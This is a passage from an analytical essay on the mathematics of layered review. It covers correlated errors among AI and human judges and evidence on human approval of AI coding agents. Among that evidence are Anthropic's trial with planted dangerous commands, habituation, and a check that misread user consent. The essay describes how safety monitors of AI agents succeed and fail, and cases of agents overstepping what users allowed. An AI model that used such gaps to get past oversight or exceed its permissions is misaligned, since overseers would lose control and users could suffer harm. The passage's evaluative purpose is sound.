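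In simple notation, suppose that a layer corrects a share c of the errors that reach it and spoils a share s of the correct decisions. If a fraction e of decisions are wrong when they arrive, the fraction wrong afterwards is

e′ = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

The layer increases errors (e′ > e) when the incoming error rate e is below s / (s + c). For a checker who corrects half of all errors (c = 0.5) and spoils 5% of correct decisions (s = 0.05), that threshold is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

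| Error rate before the check | After one check | After a second, identical check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 7.25% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 7.5% |

In the third row, the checker fixes half of the 5 errors in every 100 decisions but turns 4.75 of the 95 correct ones into errors. The same checker, working equally well, would reduce errors if the incoming error rate were above 9.1% and add errors if it were below. Repeating the check moves the error rate toward 9.1% in both cases.

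A reviewer who can only veto is a special case. In the earlier example, the second person stops 75% of the bad proposals that the first one passed and 20% of the good ones, so c = 0.75, s = 0.2 and the dividing point is 21%. If both errors are equally harmful, the second approval is worth having only when more than 21% of the proposals the first person passed are bad. This is the same condition as the break-even κ of 0.85 for removing one of two reviewers in series, expressed as the share of bad proposals among those that reach the second person.

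Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula for language models that answer a question repeatedly, seeing only their last answer each time. They estimated the two rates from one round of self-correction, and these closely predicted accuracy over five rounds for eight models and eight sets of questions. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, as the formula implies. When they added a perfect verifier that protected right answers, making s zero, accuracy converged to 100%. The models were old, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, so the fitted rates are weak evidence about current systems. The test is still evidence that two fixed rates can describe a real chain of checks, at least when the same model does all the checking.

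### What c and s look like in AI checks

A checker must flag a decision before it can repair or spoil it, so each rate is the probability of a flag times the probability that the flagged decision is then repaired or spoiled. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a check that worked well on an AI system that got 22% of its claims about molecular formulas wrong. The check flagged 82% of the wrong claims, and 97% of those ended up correct, so c was about 0.80. With almost no damage to correct claims, the formula predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was about 4%.

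On another task, formation energies, only 28% of the flags were on wrong claims, so the check flagged about 2.6 correct claims for every wrong one. Such a check reduces errors only if a flagged wrong claim is more than 2.6 times as likely to be corrected as a flagged correct claim is to be made wrong.

A check with a low c can also help if s is close to zero. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluated an AI business analyst built by Leni, Dastidar's company. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, software recalculated each workbook and a small model compared the results with the instructions. The check caught about 20% of errors, and the system then fixed about 75% of those, so c was about 0.15. Dastidar saw no case in which a false alarm damaged correct work. The check rescued six tasks, which raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, to 91.25%. In a preliminary test,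 it rescued only two tasks when the large model that had produced the workbook also did the comparing.

Small effects add up when a task has many steps. In Dastidar's example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without error only about 60% of the time. Checking every step with a c of 0.15 and an s of zero would raise that completion rate to about 65%. The checker in the table above, with a c of 0.5 and an s of 0.05, catches over three times as many errors but would lower the completion rate to 47%, because the agent's 5% error rate is below that checker's dividing point.

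Human review can also introduce errors. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes research in which adding a human to an automated decision made people more willing to use the system but its decisions less accurate.

### Who should go last

Zhong's main result is that the highest-quality layers should come last. A layer's quality is its ability to correct errors divided by the new errors it makes (c / s in the notation above).

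For example, suppose 20% of decisions start out wrong. Reviewer A corrects 80% of errors and spoils 10% of correct decisions, a ratio of 8. Reviewer B corrects 50% of errors but spoils 2% of correct decisions, a ratio of 25.

| Order | After the first reviewer | After the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| B, then A | 11.6% | 11.2% |

A works better as the first reviewer, even though it catches more errors than B, because B can then correct half of the errors A introduces. If A goes last, all of those errors remain. B's review also leaves the error rate close to 11.1%, the point below which A's review raises the error rate, so A achieves almost nothing by going second.

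The rule is easy to prove for two layers with fixed rates. The final error rate with B last, minus the rate with A last, is c_A × s_B − c_B × s_A, which is negative whenever c_B / s_B is larger than c_A / s_A. The starting error rate cancels out, so the best order doesn't depend on the quality of the incoming work, although whether a layer is worth having at all does.

In the better order, A removes 8 percentage points of error and B removes 4.2. Zhong points out that the final layer may not reduce error the most, even if it has the highest quality, because its job is mainly to avoid new mistakes. An organization that ranked its reviewers by how many errors each one fixed might therefore cut the wrong one. Cutting B would leave 12.0% of decisions wrong, compared with 11.6% after cutting A.

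Zhong finds that when people can choose how hard to work, those in early layers focus on correcting errors, while those in later layers work harder and focus on not adding new ones. The c and s measured for a person in one layer may therefore not apply in another.

### What changes as AI improves

Suppose 20% of the original decisions are wrong, a person corrects 50% of errors and spoils 5% of correct decisions, and an AI corrects 60% and spoils 3%. The ratio of the correction rate to the spoiling rate is 10 for the person and 20 for the AI, so the AI should review last. If it does, 8.2% of decisions end up wrong, compared with 9.7% in the reverse order.

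If a better AI corrects 80% of errors and turns 1% of correct decisions into errors, it leaves 4.8% of decisions wrong when it works alone. Adding a person at the end, where organizations usually put human review, raises the error rate to 7.2% if that person can change the AI's output. Having the person work before the AI instead lowers the rate to 3.7%, but this may not be worth paying for, since the person has to review about 88 decisions to prevent one error.

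Zhong concludes that generative AI is more likely to become the final decision-maker, which would reduce the need for costly human input. The main risk is hallucination, in which the AI confidently invents things. In these terms, hallucination raises s. If the better AI spoiled 10% of correct decisions instead of 1%, its ratio would fall from 80 to 8, and the person should go last again. An organization that wants to keep a person at the end for legal or ethical reasons can try to lower that person's s, for instance by letting them change a decision only when they can point to a specific mistake.

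*When Should AI Follow?* (2025) reaches a partly different conclusion with a model in which people and AI take turns searching for good solutions. In that model, putting the AI second is more valuable when the person who goes first is better, because the AI builds on that person's solutions. Under Zhong's rule, a better human reviewer makes it less important for the AI to go last. The results differ because Zhong's model fits a second stage that corrects decisions, as in loan screening, while the search model fits one that develops a draft further.

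### When the layers are not independent

The formula for e′ assumes that earlier layers don't change c and s. But earlier layers tend to remove the easy errors, so a later checker faces harder ones and corrects a smaller share. If the checker who spoils 5% of correct decisions corrects only 20% of the remaining errors, the incoming error rate below which the check does harm rises from 9% to 20%. A catch rate measured on raw proposals can therefore make a late layer look useful when it is adding errors. The organization needs to measure c on the work that reaches that layer.

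Some errors may be invisible to every checker of a given kind. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) separates these "blind" errors from detectable ones and shows that repeated correction removes only the detectable ones. If 20% of decisions are wrong and 30% of those errors are blind, the error rate can't fall below 6%, however many times similar checkers review the work. The rate can rise if the organization trains its AI on the decisions that passed review, because the AI then learns from the blind errors too.

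*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) concludes that getting below such a floor takes something new, such as another source of evidence, a formal check or human expertise. A person with a mediocre overall c may therefore still be worth keeping if they correct errors the AI can't detect.

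## What changes when reviewers make the same mistakes?

A blind spot common to every checker is an extreme case of correlated errors. Milder cases are easier to follow with two reviewers in series, each of whom approves a proposal with probability p. If their votes have a correlation of φ, both approve with probability

p² + φ × p(1 − p).

When φ is 0, the approval rate with two reviewers is p², the same as if they were independent. When φ is 1, it is p, because the second reviewer always votes as the first did. Removing one reviewer therefore raises the approval rate by (1 − φ) × p(1 − p), which is 1 − φ times the increase for independent reviewers. The correlation can differ between good and bad proposals, so φ has two values, φ_G and φ_B.

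The next table shows what happens when an organization goes from two reviewers to one. As before, each reviewer approves 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones.

| φ on good proposals | φ on bad proposals | Rise in false acceptances | Fall in false rejections | Break-even κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.8 points | 16.0 points | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.4 points | 8.0 points | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 points | 12.8 points | 3.4 |
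| 0.8 | 0.2 | 15.0 points | 3.2 points | 0.21 |

If φ is 0.5 on good and bad proposals alike, removing a reviewer has half the effect it would have with independent reviewers, but the break-even κ stays the same, and so does the case for or against removal. The break-even κ changes when the two correlations differ, because it is multiplied by (1 − φ_G) / (1 − φ_B). Suppose 10% of proposals are bad. With independent reviewers, the second approval is worth having if a false acceptance is at least 8 times as harmful as a false rejection. In the third row, it has to be about 31 times as harmful.

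Removing a second reviewer does little harm if the same bad proposals fool both reviewers. Two programmers who read code for style and never run it will pass the same broken changes, while each objects to different good ones. The last row describes roughly the opposite case, where two specialists apply the same over-strict house rules but know different parts of the system. They block mostly the same good changes but catch different faults, so removing one lets more faults through without getting many more good changes approved.

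However correlated two reviewers' mistakes are, a single reviewer's error rates stay midway between those of series approval (both must approve) and parallel approval (the second reviewer rechecks the first one's rejections). With a correlation (φ) of 0.5, 30% bad proposals, and equal costs for wrong approvals and wrong rejections, the total error rate is 24.3% in series, 21.5% with one reviewer, and 18.7% in parallel.

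An organization can't easily estimate φ_B from its own logs, because doing so requires finding the bad proposals that both reviewers passed, and those are the least likely to be discovered.

### A shared factor behind the votes

For longer chains and committees, Li and Hai model where the correlation comes from. Each reviewer forms a hidden score for how doubtful a proposal looks and approves if the score is below a cut-off. The score has two parts:

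score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

W is the same for every reviewer of a given proposal. It might reflect a misleading summary they all read or a shared gap in their training. The other part, ε, is specific to each reviewer. Both parts follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' scores. ρ is usually higher than φ because a yes-or-no decision discards much of the information in a score. For reviewers who approve 80% of good proposals, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to a φ of about 0.37.

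The model shows how much correlation weakens series approval:

| Reviewers in series | Bad accepted, independent | Bad accepted, ρ = 0.6 | Good rejected, independent | Good rejected, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 13.5% | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 9.1% | 49% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 67% | 45% |

Five reviewers would let through one bad proposal in a thousand if their errors were independent, but they let through about one in nineteen when they share errors, because a bad proposal with a favourable W looks fine to all of them. Li and Hai prove that false acceptances in series approval always rise with ρ, and that in parallel approval the extra reviewers rescue fewer good proposals as ρ rises.

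Correlation between reviewers can strengthen the case for keeping the third one. In the table, the break-even κ for dropping the third reviewer is 2.7 under independence but about 1.5 when ρ is 0.6. An organization with κ between these values should keep a correlated third reviewer but drop an independent one. This is because two correlated reviewers leave more bad proposals for the third to catch, and the third stops fewer additional good ones.

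Majority voting has a different problem. If reviewers are each right with probability p (above one half) but share errors, the error rate of an ever-larger committee no longer falls to zero. It settles at

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For voters who are right 80% of the time with ρ at 0.6, this is Φ(−0.842 / 0.775), or about 13.9%. A single voter is wrong 20% of the time, so unlimited voting removes less than a third of the errors. Three independent voters of the same accuracy are wrong only 10.4% of the time, which means that they beat any number of these correlated ones.

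When reviewers make the same mistakes, a 9–0 approval can also be weaker evidence of a proposal's quality than an 8–1 approval. This can happen if reviewers agree more closely on bad proposals than on good ones, because a unanimous vote then suggests that something has misled them all.

### What Li and Hai measured

Li and Hai measured these correlations by having 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks with known answers. The models checked factual claims against evidence, looked for planted arithmetic errors in worked solutions, reviewed short programs (some of which failed their tests), and judged whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Each model voted on every item four times, which gave 174,384 votes.

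When the same model voted again with some randomness in its output, the correlation between its hidden scores was close to 1 (median estimate 1.00, mean 0.84). Taking a majority of three votes from one model reduced the loss by only 0.001. Models from different open-weight families (models whose files anyone can download) correlated at about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Larger committees helped a little on three tasks. In fact checking, for example, the loss fell from 0.245 with three models to 0.194 with 25. On the arithmetic task, the loss rose slightly with larger committees.

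The study then measured how much an organization gains by accounting for correlation when it chooses how many approvals to require. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.3. Choosing the number of approvals from κ and each model's error rates, while assuming the models erred independently, cut the loss to 52.5. Adding the measured correlations cut it to 50.8, so more than four-fifths of the improvement came from setting the number by cost and error rates. The correlations changed the chosen number in 41% of cases, but the new number was only slightly better on average.

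An organization with little data should therefore measure p_G, p_B and κ before correlation, at least when its panel is fixed and it only has to choose a threshold. Correlation matters more for forecasting how many errors a panel will make. The model with correlations predicted losses on new items better than the one without, with an R² of 0.97 versus 0.84.

### The effective number of reviewers

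There is a simpler summary for panels that average their scores. If k reviewers have errors of equal size and every pair correlates at ρ, the variance of their average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times one reviewer's variance. Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. The number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise is

k_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve evaluators with similar training, whose biases correlate at 0.9. Together they remove bias about as well as 1.10 independent evaluators. Removing nine of them would lower that number only to 1.07. Adding more such evaluators can't raise it above 1.11 (1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation).

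Arbuzov separates lasting bias from noise, which varies from one judgment to the next. In the example, only the biases correlate. Averaging the twelve members' scores reduces the noise to 0.29 of one member's, but the result is almost as biased as one person's score. A manager who judged the panel by how little its scores fluctuate would overrate it. If the same person or model also judges a proposal at two layers of review, the same bias affects both judgments.

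The effective number measures how precise an average is, not how many reviewers an organization can remove. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that three or four judges can't simply replace a panel of ten with an effective number of 3.5, and that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### How much human panels differ

Two unusually large experiments show that human reviewers do not all reach the same judgments. In each, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

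In 2014, both committees accepted 22 of 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. About half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and 50.6% of accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

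A second committee of this kind is far from redundant. Had the conference required both approvals in 2021, it would have accepted 11% of the duplicated papers. One committee alone accepted about 23%, and at least one of the two accepted 34%. (The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw.)

The tables of votes imply a φ of about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. These figures don't measure shared errors, because nobody knows which papers were good, and two committees that recognize quality will agree for that reason alone. Suppose that a quarter of the papers were good and that each committee, erring independently, accepted 65% of the good ones and 8.5% of the rest. They would then disagree on 23% of papers, as the committees did in 2021. The experiments are therefore equally compatible with committees that share no errors and with committees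 that judge quality less well but share some tastes.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variation in a reviewer's score, after correcting for how generous the reviewer is, comes from opinions other reviewers don't share. The other half comes from shared opinions, which can still be wrong. Two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Among accepted papers, scores had no detectable relation to citations seven years later, but rejected papers with higher scores later got more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the pattern suggests reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

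### How much language models share

Language models seem to share more of their mistakes than people do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of questions, covering 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the analysis controlled for which company built them. This measure doesn't convert directly into φ, because two wrong yes-or-no votes on the same proposal always match. But it shows that models are often wrong in the same way, not merely on the same hard questions.

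Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Newer models follow the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

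*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. A simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes was right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their votes had been independent.

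Kohli tested whether judges make the same mistakes because some items are hard for everyone, using disagreement among human annotators to measure difficulty. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or between 13% and 34% with finer difficulty bands, depending on the dataset. The cause doesn't change the effect of removing a layer, since a reviewer who fails on the same cases as a colleague adds little either way. But it matters to someone looking for a better second reviewer, because there won't be one if the cases are hard for everyone.

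*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product data, and *SynthAVE* found that they were worth about 2.6 votes. The results of these studies line up fairly well:

| Panel of AI judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Three top models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
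| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six top models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

*RoPoLL* (2026) finds a ceiling of roughly 1.4 to 2 effective judges for a pool of 13 models. But it correlates the judges' scores, not their errors, so part of the agreement may reflect real differences in quality, as with the NeurIPS committees.

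Buying the second AI from another company may not help much. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family correlated at 0.53 and judges from different families at 0.34. The difference was much smaller in Kohli's panel, where the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear difference once they controlled for capability. Changing the prompt had almost no effect in Kohli's tests, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. But Li and Hai found that open-weight models shared fewer errors when they reasoned first, with no clear change for the strongest models.

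Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of top models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the extra independence didn't make up for the weaker models' mistakes. The mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three top models.

Kohli also removed the nine judges one at a time, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the removal of a review layer. Accuracy rose in six of the nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges, raised it by 1.3 points. Such a judge mostly reinforces mistakes that others already make.

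### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Proposals increasingly come from AI. *Odds Law* shows that a check multiplies the odds of good work by p_G / p_B, assuming the checker's errors are independent of the author's. That assumption is doubtful when similar models write and review.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

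The approval rate for bad changes, p_B, is higher when the reviewer resembles the author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reviewer approves 90% of good changes, 15% of bad changes written by people, and 40% of bad changes written by its own model. Its approval then multiplies the odds that a change is good by 6 if a person wrote it, but by only 2.25 if its own model did. A team that measured its AI reviewer on human code and then let an AI write the code would be using the wrong p_B.

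### Does an AI err differently from a person?

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people and AI on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive behaviour and factual claims. They collected judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer of three people per item. These small committees were right on 62.5% of items. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. (The study deliberately chose tasks on which both would make mistakes.)

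Errors by people and models correlated at 0.41, while errors by Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60. On 12.7% of all items, the human committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%, and no way of combining their answers can correct those errors. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of items.

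The potential gain was hard to achieve. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations for deciding, item by item, whether to follow the people or the model, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each configuration, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two. Showing people the AI's suggestions beforehand made their errors overlap more with the AI's, partly because people tend to copy its answer.

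People and models may share even more errors in forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a strong correlation between their forecasting errors and a weaker one on a set of social science studies. Instructing the model to take a contrarian view, correct for human mistakes or rely on different information didn't reliably make its errors more useful.

When an AI replaces a second person, it matters whether the first person's errors overlap less with the AI's than with a colleague's. There is little evidence on this, and some of it is unfavourable to the AI. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This is well below the correlation of 0.41 between people and models in the tests by Shi and colleagues. The tasks differ, though, and Kohli's method treats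 annotators as interchangeable, so it misses any individual annotator's consistent bias across items. The answer key was also the majority view of the same annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. Two colleagues with the same training and checklist probably overlap more than strangers labelling sentences do.

### The same rejection at every firm

Shared errors also matter between organizations. A job applicant needs only one offer, so applying to several firms works like parallel approval. If five firms each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time and err independently, all five reject the applicant only 0.03% of the time. With ρ at 0.6, this rises to about 3.6%. If all five use the same model in the same way, it is 20%, because an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm is rejected by all of them.

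No single firm would see this in its own records, because each still rejects 20% of good applicants. But each false rejection now does more harm. A good applicant whom one firm rejects usually finds work elsewhere if other firms judge differently, but finds none if they all use the same model. A firm that replaces its recruiters with the model its competitors use may therefore underestimate the total harm from its false rejections, and so overestimate κ.

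Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market using real résumés and job descriptions and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and therefore not wrongly rejected. If every firm used the same model for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

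The results changed in a second simulation, where each firm hired one person and each applicant could take only one job. If every firm prefers the same few people, most firms lose them to a competitor and hire someone they ranked lower. The applicants who found work then got jobs they liked better, because the favourites had many offers to choose from. Sending out many applications also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

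Employers' interests differed because, in this simulation, they gained more from better models than from more varied ones. Their hires matched human ratings best when each firm used a recent model from a different AI company, even though the recent models shared more errors than a random selection did. The match was worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model.

The second simulation is a reason not to treat the interview figures as a forecast of unemployment. Its result is less reassuring where organizations have no places to fill, as when several banks use the same model to detect fraud. A bank that closes a good customer's account doesn't need to replace that customer, and the other banks have no reason to move down a list.

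### Copies and colleagues who err differently

The normal model shows how much independence helps when two reviewers combine their scores as well as possible. Each unaided reviewer in the running example is right 78% of the time when the threshold is set so that they are equally accurate on good and bad proposals.

| Who reviews | Correlation of scores | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 78% |
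| Two people | 0.6 | 80% |
| A person and an equally accurate AI | 0.2 | 84% |
| A person and an AI that is right 70% of the time | 0.2 | 80% |
| Two people who err independently | 0 | 86% |

These correlations are assumptions, chosen to show the size of the effect. In the fourth row, an AI that is clearly less accurate than the second person is an equally good second reviewer because it makes different mistakes from the first reviewer. An organization that ranked candidates for the second review by individual accuracy would choose the person over the AI.

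The table also assumes that the two reviewers' judgments are combined ideally, which Shi and colleagues couldn't achieve by comparing how confident each reviewer was. Requiring both to approve is not a substitute, because it also blocks more good proposals when they make different mistakes, so cases where they disagree need a tiebreaker.

Copies of one AI are a poor substitute for separate checks. Running the same model three times triples the cost, but Li and Hai found that it leaves the errors almost unchanged. The same applies when one instance of an AI screens a change, a second reviews it and a third signs it off, unless each has different information or a different test to run. A bad change that gets past the first instance will probably get past the others. An update that makes the model more lenient also weakens all three checks at once.

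Accuracy can still matter more than independence. One AI that is right 88% of the time is more accurate than every pair in the table, so replacing two people with it would reduce errors, even though nobody would be left to catch the remaining 12%. A second copy of the AI would not catch those errors either. A person might catch some, and how many depends on whether they judge the proposal before or after seeing the AI's conclusion.

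## Do people who approve AI work catch its mistakes?

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant a mistake and see whether they stop it. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They used the coding agent in a test environment and answered its requests for permission. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The automated check behind auto mode judged the same commands.

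The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Replacing the person with the check cuts false acceptances from 910 to 116. Keeping the person as a second approver after the check cuts them only slightly further, to 110. If the two had erred independently, people would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check missed, leaving about 100. They stopped only 5.2%. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people too. Although the correlation between their errors is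 weak (φ ≈ 0.09), the second approver caught fewer than half as many bad commands as they would have if the errors were independent.

Whether six catches justify the extra layer depends on how rare dangerous commands are. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a person would have to read about 175,000 commands to stop one that the check had missed, which would take about 240 hours at five seconds each. Protecting a bank's production database might justify that much work, but few other projects would.

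### How far the trial's result extends

Anthropic has an interest in this result. It sells the agent, and it reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

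Real users also know what they wanted, which the testers didn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could take "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. The person who typed that request knows whether they meant to allow that, so real users may catch more of these commands than the testers did.

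The trial also counted only misses, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%. Some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so they can't show whether people would have done worse.

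Those two rates depend on where Anthropic set the threshold. The check first runs a fast filter, which alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower second stage then releases most of what the filter flagged, which cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The break-even κ for adding that stage is (0.085 − 0.004) / (0.17 − 0.066), or about 0.78. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the second stage is worth adding unless a dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another route.

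Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial, since users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

The kind of review also matters. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users catch, because someone may reject a sound plan if they prefer another approach, and a perfect reviewer would approve almost every command if almost every command were safe. Still, the difference suggests that the same people engage more with a plan than with a stream of single commands. The trial tested only the review of commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes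 changes to production systems.

### Habituation

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that has always been harmless. Part of the drop may instead be because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

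Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, makes the same argument from experience. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Brandwine says that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compares them to nurses, who run to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after weeks of false ones. Brandwine would keep human approval for the few places that absolutely need it. Elsewhere, Amazon relies on automated limits and "accountability end to end", Brandwine's term for making whoever deploys an agent answer for what it does. This accountability gives people a reason to set agents up carefully, but it doesn't stop a bad command that is about to run.

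Amazon also has a commercial interest here. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that its customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each step. In December, Amazon's cloud business was offering Greenlight, a service that blocks agents' actions that break a customer's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

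In March, by contrast, Amazon's retail business had added the reviews described earlier. In the one outage that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Brandwine's view is compatible with these reviews, because a senior engineer who reviews a change to a critical system makes one considered decision, whereas an agent's user may face hundreds of approval prompts in a session.

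Habituation may affect code review as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

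Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents also improved, because they had no measure of code quality. They argue that habituation fits better because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code gives reviewers less to comment on, so that pattern fits both explanations. It is similarly hard to tell from interviews and surveys why people keep approving AI work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

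### Rare mistakes

People miss a larger share of bad cases when bad cases are rare, even if they are not tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping objects, as in an airport scanner. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

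That response is partly sensible, because when the share of bad proposals falls, κ falls too and the best threshold becomes more lenient. It does harm when missing a bad proposal would cause severe damage and reviewers adjust only to how often bad proposals appear. For example, a reviewer who has approved 500 harmless commands has learned a lot about how common dangerous commands are, but not how much damage one could do.

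Rarity also makes it harder for a person to catch the dangerous commands that get past a good automated check. By stopping 89% of dangerous commands, the check makes them about nine times rarer among those the person sees. The testers in Anthropic's trial reviewed commands that no check had filtered, so people reviewing after a check may do worse than the testers' six catches out of 116.

### Deference to the AI

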